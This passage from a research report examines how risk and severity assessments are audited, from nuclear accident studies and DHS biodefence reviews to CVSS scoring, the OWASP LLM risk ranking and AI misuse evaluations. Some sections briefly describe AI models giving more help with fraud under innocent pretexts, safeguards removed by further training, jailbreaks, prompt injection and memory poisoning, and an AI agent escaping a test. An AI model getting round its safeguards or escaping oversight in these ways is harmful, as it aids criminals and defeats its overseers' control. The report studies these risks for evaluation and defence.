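The NRC analysed each accident twice, once with successful use of the extra equipment and once without, but did not estimate how likely success was. Some of Peach Bottom's portable equipment stood outside under a tarpaulin, and the analysis with successful use assumed that it would survive the earthquake. Both plants have two reactors, yet the team assumed that operators would have to deal with an accident at only one. The team also counted only deaths, not economic or environmental damage.

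The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, when SOARCA was nearly complete. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to reactors similar to those at Peach Bottom, which supports SOARCA's choice to focus mainly on blackouts. Consistent with SOARCA's figures, nobody died of acute radiation sickness, although the wind carried much of the release out to sea.

But three cores melted at Fukushima, and SOARCA had considered only one reactor at a time. SOARCA had also stopped counting releases after 48 hours, by which time the NRC expected crews to have equipment from elsewhere working. Fukushima's releases went on for much longer. The NRC added an appendix on these differences, but the comparison was only qualitative because information from the damaged reactors was still incomplete.

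### Precursor analysis and the Browns Ferry fire

Lewis and colleagues had recommended studying precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 in response to their report. Its analysts take the failures in a real event as given and, as the NRC (1999) explains, map them onto the accident sequences in a risk model. They then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed:

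P(core damage | observed failures) = sum, over all sequences that fit the event, of P(remaining failures | observed failures)

The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. For a fault that lasted for some time without causing an accident, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage.

The Reactor Safety Study contains an early example of this calculation. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that engineers had thought were independent. Seven of the reactor's 11 pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. By then, the only pump still adding water was too small to do so for long. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

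Losing the last four valves earlier would have been more dangerous, because the core was hotter and boiling off water faster. The study team assumed that their time of failure followed an exponential distribution with an average of 5.5 hours. The probability of failure before 5.5 hours is then

1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

The team combined this with probabilities for other steps, including repairs, and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the fire would have led to a core melt. At the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, that equals the risk from 67 reactor-years of ordinary operation. Although no core melted, the fire also contributes to an estimate of how often cores melt. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years in total by 1978, so the fire contributes 1/300 ÷ 300, or about one melt in 90,000 reactor-years. That is more than a fifth of the study's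 estimated rate.

Lewis and colleagues objected to the 63% figure. The four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because frequent use had emptied it. Their failure time depended on how much air the tank held and how fast the operators used it, so treating it as random was a mistake. By the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next one. The reviewers declined to say whether 1 in 300 was better than other people's estimates.

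They also pointed out that a reader of the Reactor Safety Study would not have learned that fire was an important cause of accidents. A precursor can reveal a gap like this in a risk model, but analysts must fill the gap before they can calculate a reliable probability. Similarly, if an AI agent escaped from a test and nobody had modelled the remaining steps to serious harm, analysts could not reliably calculate the probability of that harm.

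The programme's usual calculation also stops at core damage. A high probability is a reason to take a severe accident seriously, but to estimate how many people it would kill, an auditor still needs information about the radioactive release, the weather and the exposed population.

Physical evidence can replace some assumptions about the probability of an accident. After damage was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC planned to use models and laboratory analysis of the damaged metal to estimate the probability that the lid would have given way and let the cooling water escape.

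## Outside scientific review of United States biodefence risk assessments

The specialists who reviewed the Reactor Safety Study found its faults by checking its assumptions and calculations against other research. The National Research Council, which carried out studies for the US National Academies, later did the same for two biological risk assessments by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). One ranked bioterrorism threats, and the Council published its review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, in 2008. The other estimated the danger of an accidental escape from a planned animal disease laboratory. Too few real attacks or escapes had occurred to test either assessment.

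### A ranking of bioterrorism threats

DHS finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents, and DHS intended the ranking to guide spending on biodefence. Dozens of experts estimated how likely each step of an attack was, and computer models estimated the deaths. For each agent, DHS then calculated

risk = sum, over all scenarios, of P(scenario) × expected deaths in that scenario

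The ranking therefore mixed likelihood with severity. DHS also divided every result by the total for all 28 agents, so the average risks added up to 1. Readers could see that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but they could not recover the number of deaths behind either figure. If DHS had overestimated every death toll a thousandfold, the published results would have been the same.

The National Academies' reviewers wrote in their chapter on method, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, that converting the results to relative risks had irreparably damaged them for decision-makers. DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that White House staff wanted relative risks, and that it could remove the conversion at the push of a button.

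The reviewers received briefings, interviewed the model's developers and eventually obtained the full, secret report. The report contained no complete mathematical model, so DHS wrote one at the reviewers' request. The reviewers stopped deliberating in May 2007, before DHS had finished its 2008 update.

DHS said the reviewers had also examined the wrong model of how disease spreads and how treatment limits it, because they relied on a briefing about plans for 2008 and on comments from an outside epidemiologist who had spent only an hour on the work. In 2006, DHS had applied the type of model they criticised to only six of the 28 agents. DHS also saw no sign that the reviewers had considered its 1,800 pages of electronic appendices.

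DHS points out that the National Academies' *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) called the method adequate but incomplete. The same committee was more critical in its final review, advising against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. It had found errors in the mathematics and statistics, and it thought the disease models needed data that nobody had. DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results.

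Some of the complexity was also unnecessary. DHS had asked its experts for a range of probabilities for each event, with a weight for each value, when a single average probability would have given the same results. But the most important objection was to how DHS had modelled terrorists.

### Why an attacker is not like a failing component

DHS borrowed its method from nuclear safety. Analysts draw a tree of possible events and give each branch a probability. This works for equipment such as valves, because strengthening a pump does not make a valve more likely to fail. It works less well for attackers, who can choose another target if they find one well defended.

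Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at one target and 900 at a second. Experts think there is an 80% chance that attackers will choose the first, so the expected death toll is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 900 = 980. The government then protects the first target completely. If the analysts leave the probabilities unchanged, the expected toll falls to 0.2 × 900 = 180, and the new defences seem to save 800 lives. But if the attackers switch to the second target, the toll is 900 and the defences save only 80 lives.

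The reviewers therefore wanted analysts to calculate the probability of each choice from the attackers' aims, instead of asking experts for it. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, describes three ways to do this. In one of them, the government chooses defences d, the attackers see them and choose an attack a, and the government responds with measures m that reduce the damage:

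minimum over d, maximum over a, minimum over m, of [damage(d, a) − reduction(d, a, m)]

The attackers in this model always choose the attack that does the most damage, so the result is a worst case. The reviewers acknowledge that it is very conservative for the defender.

DHS thought the model assumed that terrorists knew too much. It argued that the government could not always predict the consequences of an attack even with sophisticated models, so attackers were unlikely to know which plan would kill the most people. A realistic model would need data on how many deaths attackers expect, which DHS did not have. DHS added that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities, and that one of the reviewers had defended this approach at a meeting.

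This is a partial answer because, although an expert can allow for an attacker's known preferences when estimating a probability, the estimate may no longer hold once the government changes its defences. DHS would therefore have to ask the experts again for every new defence it considered.

The reviewers could not measure how wrong the ranking was, but some thought it made the threat look too small. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, applied the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

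The method adds up all the scenarios, so small probabilities do not by themselves cause an underestimate. The total is too low if experts give the deadliest options less weight than attackers would. Even then, the estimated death toll of each attack could be accurate, so an auditor should check the severity figures separately.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made nearly the opposite complaint, that DHS emphasised scenarios with severe consequences and gave little consideration to evidence about what attackers wanted to do and could do.

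The reviewers suggested red teaming, a test that does not require a real attack. People with limited resources and information play the attackers and try to defeat the defenders. DHS could then compare the mock attackers' choices with the scenarios its model rated highly. A red team can reveal an option the assessors have missed, but it cannot show how many people a real attack would kill.

DHS said its 2008 update already included several of the interim recommendations, and it planned to study models of attackers' decisions starting in 2009. DHS kept the relative scale, in a form that one of the reviewers had helped to improve. It also promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates, which left it to judge which ones qualified. Parnell and colleagues wrote that nothing in the 2008 update would have changed the committee's findings.

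### Two estimates of an escape from a laboratory

The second assessment concerned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, which DHS planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on foreign animal diseases. Congress ordered DHS to assess the risks of the site and blocked construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. DHS estimated how likely foot-and-mouth disease virus was to escape by accident and how much harm an outbreak would do. It left out terrorism and other deliberate acts.

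The first reviewers concluded in 2010 that flawed methods and assumptions might have led DHS to underestimate the risk. Congress ordered a revision and a second review, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The table compares the two estimates. The annual figure for 2010 assumes the same risk every year.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
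|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | An outbreak after an escape by either of the two riskiest routes | Any accidental release through 142 kinds of event |
| Probability over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Probability per year | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The reviewers had suspected that the first estimate was too low, but the second gave an annual probability about 1,100 times lower. Given the same evidence, the second estimate should have been higher, because it covered many more events and counted every release, whether or not an outbreak followed.

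The second group of reviewers attributed much of the fall to questionable assumptions. Better building plans might explain part of it, since according to DHS the design was 15% complete for the first assessment and 65% complete for the second. But the reviewers found that DHS had not clearly taken the new plans into account.

One of these concerned human error. The 2010 reviewers had agreed with DHS that it was the most likely cause of an escape. In 2012, DHS assumed very low error rates, apparently without support from published research or experience. The National Research Council notes that, for at least one route, DHS assumed the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people at similar facilities.

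DHS also treated all events as independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. But if one in ten failures of the first safeguard comes from a power cut that also disables the second, both will fail about once in 10,000 times. Assuming independence would then make the estimate 100 times too low.

Errors from optimistic inputs also compound when analysts multiply them. If each of four numbers is ten times too low, their product is 10,000 times too low. The reviewers found that DHS had sometimes chosen the values that gave the lowest risk when other data supported a higher estimate, and had described optimistic values as conservative.

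DHS also made errors that exaggerated the risk. It used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which overstated the frequency of dangerous earthquakes by a factor of perhaps 20. It ignored the strength of the structure and assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the available material.

These overestimates made the total look less optimistic than it was. DHS estimated that natural hazards were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as the laboratory's daily operation, so daily operation accounted for only about one twenty-first of the total, or roughly one release in a million years. Two years earlier, two routes within daily operation alone had implied an outbreak every 42 years. If DHS had corrected only the earthquake and tornado figures, its total would have fallen further and probably become less accurate.

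The reviewers thought DHS had underrated severity as well. When it modelled an outbreak, DHS assumed that the authorities would have much better surveillance, vaccines and emergency plans by the time the laboratory opened, but there was no sign that they would. It also did not consider that the disease might spread out of control and become permanently established in the United States. The reviewers concluded that DHS had probably underestimated the size and length of an outbreak, and had carried these errors into its estimate of the economic cost.

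The reviewers praised DHS for improving the assessment since 2010, citing its clearer descriptions, more conventional methods and better model of how the disease would spread. They also judged the building plans sound, and warned against taking their criticism of the assessment as criticism of the building. But they still considered the assessment inadequate for judging the laboratory's risks.

### A classification of flaws

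A long list of objections does not show which ones matter most. Rae and colleagues sort 78 possible flaws in risk assessments into four levels. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of the flaws in all the levels below it. They add an ideal level above the fourth, which they say nobody can reach.

They applied the scheme to the 2010 laboratory review and found 39 of the 78 flaws in it: two at Level One, 21 at Level Two, 12 at Level Three and four at Level Four. They did not classify the 2008 and 2012 reviews. The table sorts the main objections from those two reviews using the scheme's definitions.

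| Level | Meaning | Bioterrorism, 2008 | Laboratory, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: unrepeatable | Readers cannot reconstruct how the assessors reached their results | No complete mathematical model in the report | Reviewers could not verify many of the results |
| Two: invalid | Errors in the analysis greatly outweigh the uncertainty under study | Model treats attackers' choices as random events | Outbreak model relies on emergency plans that may never exist |
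| Three: valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as the uncertainty under study | Disease models are too detailed for the data | Unsupported rates of human error; false assumption of independence |
| Four: accurate but challengeable | Competent people can disagree because the evidence does not settle the question | None of the main objections | Limited data on how an outbreak would spread |

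Much of the dispute over the bioterrorism assessment was about which level to assign one objection. The reviewers argued that treating attackers' choices as random made the assessment invalid. DHS consulted other experts and concluded that the question was open to scientific debate, which would make it a Level Four matter. A document review cannot settle such a dispute if both sides have the same documents and neither has a record of attacks.

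The scheme gives auditors a sensible order of work, starting with missing documentation, because they cannot check a calculation that they cannot reconstruct. However, Rae and colleagues call the scheme a hypothesis. They tested their list of flaws against nine published reviews and found all but two of the flaws in at least one review. But they assigned the levels using their own judgement of how badly each flaw could undermine an assessment.

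One of their examples casts doubt on that order, because a Level Three flaw made the result meaningless. Level Three flaws, which include false independence, are supposed to distort a result without dominating it. Yet Rae and colleagues once saw an estimate of 1 × 10⁻⁷² for the probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that its 12 restraining bolts would fail independently. Giving each bolt a one-in-a-million chance of failure and multiplying all 12 probabilities produces the same figure.

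They acknowledge that their list, drawn partly from earlier reviews, could also omit flaws that reviewers rarely or never detect. They found limited evidence on how well expert review works.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A reviewer who finds no flaws may have missed one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that an assessment of a very unlikely disaster must allow for its own reasoning being wrong. If A means that the argument is sound and X means that the disaster happens, then

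P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Assessors usually report only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. When that probability is tiny, even a small chance that the argument is flawed can matter more. Suppose someone was 99% sure that the 2012 laboratory estimate of 0.11% over 50 years was sound, and would otherwise have gone back to the 2010 figure of 70%. They would put the probability at 0.99 × 0.11% + 0.01 × 70%, or about 0.8%, which is about seven times the 2012 estimate.

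The same reasoning works for severity, with expected harm in place of probability. Suppose that an assessor has a 99% credible argument that an event would cause 10 casualties, and that there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the event would cause 100,000. The expected number of casualties is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 9.9 + 1,000 ≈ 1,010

The calculation shows how much a severity rating can depend on a possibility that the assessor has not analysed. But the 1% and the 100,000 also need evidence, because without it anyone could justify almost any rating by imagining a larger disaster. If the chance of a flaw were 0.1%, the expected number of casualties would be about 110. If the chance stayed at 1% but the flawed case meant 1,000 casualties, the expected number would be about 20.

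A flaw in an argument can also mean that the true harm is smaller. Correcting the laboratory's earthquake estimate, for example, would have lowered the estimated risk. The figure for the flawed case should therefore be an average over everything that might be true if the argument fails, including outcomes with fewer than 10 casualties.

Auditors can look for evidence on the 1% by examining how often reviewers have found serious errors in similar assessments, and on the 100,000 by checking what limits the toll, such as the number of people who could be exposed. If they find none, they can report the 10 casualties with the assumptions behind them and leave the 1,010 out of the rating.

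## Severity scores for software flaws and harmful AI answers

Security analysts and AI evaluators rate thousands of separate items, such as software flaws or a model's answers to criminal requests. An auditor can therefore give the same items to many raters, or to one rater twice, and count how often the ratings differ. The biodefence reviewers could not do this because they had only two large assessments to review.

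### How a software flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, sets out the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues studied how people use the previous version, 3.1.

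An analyst using version 3.1 answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four are about the attack: whether it works over a network or needs closer access, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. Three are about damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called Scope, is whether the damage can reach beyond the flawed component.

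Each answer has a fixed number. If the damage stays within the component, the formula is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A measure the three kinds of damage, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four terms describe the attack and are higher when it is easier. If the damage can spread, analysts use a slightly different formula for impact and multiply the sum by 1.08, capping the result at 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or more are Critical.

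A flaw that does the maximum damage of all three kinds has an impact of 5.9. If the attack is as easy as possible, exploitability adds 3.9 and the flaw scores 9.8, which is Critical. If the attack is as hard as possible, exploitability adds only 0.1 and the same damage scores 6.0, which is Medium. FIRST calls the result severity, but other fields would treat the difficulty of an attack as part of likelihood.

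The US standards agency NIST warns on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS does not measure risk, but 56% of the participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues used it in their risk assessments. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the basic score as a worst case that does not account for where the software runs. Analysts can use optional scores to adjust it for local conditions, but only 55% of the participants used them at work.

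### Raters who disagree with each other and with themselves

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years of experience using it. Each rated four of eight common flaws. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The official examples count opening the page as an action by another person, but only 58% of the raters agreed.

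That answer can change the severity level. The table gives the possible scores for such a flaw if the attack works over a network, needs no account or special conditions, and does a low level of damage to confidentiality and integrity.

| Must another person act? | Damage stays within the component | Damage can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.4, Medium | 6.1, Medium |
| No | 6.5, Medium | 7.2, High |

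The official answers give a severity score of 6.1. A rater who disagrees only about the visitor's action gets 7.2, and may put the flaw ahead of others that deserve attention sooner.

Scope caused the most trouble. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws used to test it, about 60% of raters said the damage would stay within the component and about 40% said it could spread. The majority was wrong about two of the five, so the raters' answers had little to do with which flaw they were rating.

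The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when all raters agree. For one flaw, about 60% of raters chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", giving a coefficient of 0.75. For another, 70% chose "network" and 30% chose "local", giving a coefficient of only 0.33. The coefficient treats the answers as steps on a scale, where "network" is next to "adjacent network" but two steps from "local". In the CVSS formula, however, changing "network" to "adjacent network" can lower a score by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the 1.4 points for changing it to "local". An auditor should check how much a disagreement changes the score before relying on the coefficient.

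The survey also included two weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, such as a web server that reveals its software version. Under the CVSS rules, a flaw that does no damage scores zero, but fewer than 10% of raters gave either weakness that score. Some worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant claimed that an attack needed physical access because that answer lowered the score to Low.

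Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two flaws each, and 68% of these participants changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 were higher and 24 lower, so the raters had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of CVSS ratings in general. The researchers chose questions that experts had found difficult, and for the second survey they picked two flaws that had already divided the raters. At work, colleagues also often review scores. Still, years of experience with CVSS made no difference to the number of correct answers. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of the participants had never read them.

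"Correct" here means only that an answer matched the official guidance. The formula behind the scores may still be wrong. Wunder and colleagues cite a critique by Spring and colleagues that found no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula.

FIRST has since changed the questions that caused some of these disagreements. In version 4.0, analysts rate damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems, and they can describe another person's involvement as passive or active, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. Wunder and colleagues' results do not show whether these changes have made ratings more consistent.

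### An expert ranking compared with public records

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares expert ratings with records of real events. The OWASP list ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), and organisations use it to decide which defences to build. Lambros and Wilson both lead the project that produces the list. They ran their analysis before OWASP published the 2026 list in August.

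About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. For comparison, Lambros and Wilson collected 6,639 records from public databases and used three language models to sort them into the same 20 categories. The models misclassified many records, and the share that belonged in their assigned category ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model to correct the counts for these errors, then ranked the categories by how often incidents occurred.

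They could compare 17 categories. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The true agreement could therefore be moderate, or no better than chance. The two rankings differed most on these five risks:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: hostile instructions that take over a model | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning: planting false data in a model's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
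| Attacks through the tools a model can use | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate abuse of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer an explanation for each difference. Developers actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. Attacks on memory and tools are too new to have produced many recorded incidents. Reports of deepfakes raise the counts for misinformation and deliberate abuse, although many of them involve no flaw in a language model.

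These explanations are plausible, but the authors arrived at them after seeing the results. The authors also conclude that the expert ranking is robust, partly because the order of the risks held up when four language models, including the original three, each sorted a test set of the records. That test didn't use the experts' votes, so it shows only that the incident ranking depends little on which model does the sorting. The combined ranking is also hard to change by design, because the votes make up 75% of it.

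More fundamentally, the records are a weak test of severity because of where they come from. About 95% are from databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry shows that somebody found a flaw, whether or not anyone used it to cause harm. The rest are from a database of AI controversies built largely on news reports, so it is likely to include a deepfake of a politician but may miss a poisoned memory that a company quietly repairs.

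The experts' ranking could differ from even a complete incident record, because the experts rated importance, which can include severity, while the incident ranking counts only frequency. Suppose one kind of attack happens 100 times a year and costs £1,000 each time, and another happens once a year and costs £1 million. The incident ranking puts the frequent attack first, but the rare one does ten times as much damage in total. An expert who ranked the rare attack first would be right, but that answer would still lower kappa.

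The low kappa is therefore not evidence that the experts overrated prompt injection or underrated misinformation. To test whether they did, an auditor would need the loss from each incident and separate expert scores for severity and likelihood. The labels also need checking, because only one reviewer sorted 1,200 of the records by hand, rejecting the language models' labels for 553 of them, and no second person has repeated the work.

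### Borrowing incidents from similar products

A new product has no incidents of its own, but similar products may have some. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that searches 2,034 AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. The language model GPT-4o describes each product and incident by eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the type of user. The system then ranks the incidents by how many features they share with the product and how similar their descriptions are.

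For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. It also generates a scenario in which something similar could happen in the new product and shows ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which users can change.

A borrowed incident is better evidence that a failure is possible than of how much harm it would do. Leaked receipts might cause less distress or more financial loss than leaked conversations. The harm also depends on the wallet's safeguards and number of users. One participant in the study pointed out that an incident about using data without consent would not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent.

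That study had 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers who knew AI well. They drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. On average, they rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including quality and confidence. But the study had no control group, so a second look at the plan might have produced the same improvement, and nobody independent rated the plans. One participant said that the incidents made a rating based on gut feeling "feel more defensible", but they could have the same effect on a wrong rating.

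The evidence that RiskLens finds relevant incidents is a little stronger. GPT-4o rated RiskLens's suggestions above those of a simpler text search in 86% of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so RiskLens may have learned to match GPT-4o's scoring. The researchers checked 50 comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. They did not test whether the harmfulness ratings were accurate.

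### A scale for help with fraud

Evaluators can also rate a model's answers before anyone has misused them. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute did this for 14 models, testing them on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives.

They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage. One stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security.

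The researchers scored the models' answers on two scales, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far the information went beyond an ordinary web search. Police and policy specialists helped at every step. In workshops, they checked that the stages matched real crimes, judged whether the researchers' scenarios were priority threats, suggested changes to the prompts and assessed the scales. They also supplied examples for each level and scored some of the answers.

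| Level | Readiness for use | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | Similar to a basic search |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Ready to use | Detailed guidance that covers problems |
| 5 | Tool that works with human supervision | New or hard-to-find details |
| 6 | Tool that works almost alone | Predictions of future developments |

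There were more than 20,000 answers, too many for the specialists to score, so the researchers looked for a language model that scored like them and chose GPT-4.1. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with the humans on readiness was 0.72, compared with 0.85 between the humans. For information, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. The uncertainty ranges overlapped on both scales.

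Most answers gave little help. For readiness, 88.5% scored one or two and 5.6% four or more. For information, 67.5% scored one or two and 7.5% four or more. Further training had removed the safeguards from two of the models, and 22.5% of their answers scored four or more for readiness. An innocent pretext raised scores on average by 0.86 points for readiness and 1.20 for information. Simple instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards had almost no effect.

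Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave criminals relatively little help unless someone worked hard to get round the safeguards. The scores measure the quality of answers, not how many victims would lose money or how much. The specialists judged from experience what a web search would find, and nobody ran the searches for comparison. The prompts were fixed, but a criminal could react to each answer and press for more. All the tests used text, although many reported AI frauds involve fake images or video. The results apply only to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and developers have since released more capable ones.

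### How automated graders get ratings wrong

An automated grader can overrate an answer that agrees to a harmful request but contains nothing useful, such as a promise of instructions followed by a few vague remarks. Researchers knew about this problem by 2024, when the StrongREJECT benchmark gave refusals no points and scored other answers by how specific and convincing they were.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *HarmMetric Eval* that the problem persisted. They counted an answer as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful. For each request, they collected harmful answers and eight harmless ones that were safe, irrelevant or useless. They then tested whether nearly 20 grading methods ranked the harmful answers above the harmless ones. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. Language models tended to overrate answers that agreed to the request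 but gave no useful help, even when instructed to treat them as harmless.

Two older methods that mainly count shared words, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than the language models. Both compare each answer with a known harmful one, which Yang and colleagues supplied for every request. An auditor investigating a new kind of misuse may have no such answer.

False answers that sound dangerous can also mislead graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper on the reliability of automated safety graders, cites research in which such answers fooled safety classifiers. A grader without specialist knowledge may not be able to tell a working method from a plausible but made-up one.

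Overrating matters most when high scores are rare. In the fraud evaluation, 5.6% of answers scored four or more for readiness. If GPT-4.1 had given such a score to 3% of the answers that should have scored lower, about half of the high scores would be mistakes. The overall agreement coefficient does not measure this error rate. Specialists could estimate it by rescoring a sample of the high-scoring answers. They would also need to check some low-scoring answers for harm that the grader missed.

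A grader is likely to miss harm when a criminal splits a task into innocent-looking steps. Advice on writing a dating profile, gaining someone's trust and asking a friend for money could each seem harmless, but together they could form a plan for a romance scam. A grader that scores each answer alone may give every one a two.

Mai and colleagues reduced this problem by showing GPT-4.1 the earlier prompts and answers in each conversation. The model still scored one answer at a time, and the researchers reported the distribution of those scores rather than a score for each complete plan. Twelve level-two answers together might help a criminal more than any one of them alone. Specialists could test how much this matters by scoring the same conversations twice, first answer by answer and then as a whole.

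## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

For epidemics, forecasting researchers have tried to estimate harm more directly than the fraud evaluators did, by asking experts how likely it is that many people will die. There are no AI-enabled epidemics on record to check the answers against, but researchers can already check some forecasts that such panels have made about AI models.

### The panel and its estimates

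The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters (people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

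The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a particular capability, and some of these scenarios also included safeguards. The table gives four of the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
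| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. The last row describes a scenario in which developers keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate is also a forecast, since nobody had tested the measures together.

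The institute set the severity in advance, at 100,000 deaths or more, and asked the experts only for the likelihood. Their answers therefore give a minimum expected harm of 300 deaths a year at 0.3% and 1,500 at 1.5%. They don't show whether the experts were imagining 100,000 deaths or 100 million.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario with similar probabilities, in which AI helps more science students to synthesise viruses like influenza and the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The paper's estimate is about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies 1.7 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, depending on whether the 10,000 covers the whole risk or only the increase. Someone could therefore accept the institute's 1.5% and still be wrong about the death toll by a factor of 17 or more.

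### The virology test

The test in the table is the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers also run on new models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, so a model can beat the typical expert on those questions and still get most of them wrong.

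The institute also set a higher threshold, matching the best of five teams of virologists, which most participants expected AI to reach only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. A second capability, strong performance on long questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived earlier than expected.

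By the panel's own reasoning, the 0.3% baseline is now out of date. A baseline averages the risk if models pass the test and the risk if they don't, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose an expert gave models a 5% chance of passing by early 2026, the date assumed in the scenarios, and put the risk at 1.5% if they did. For a baseline of 0.3%, the expert must have put the risk at about 0.24% if they didn't. Now that a model has passed, the 1.5% estimate applies.

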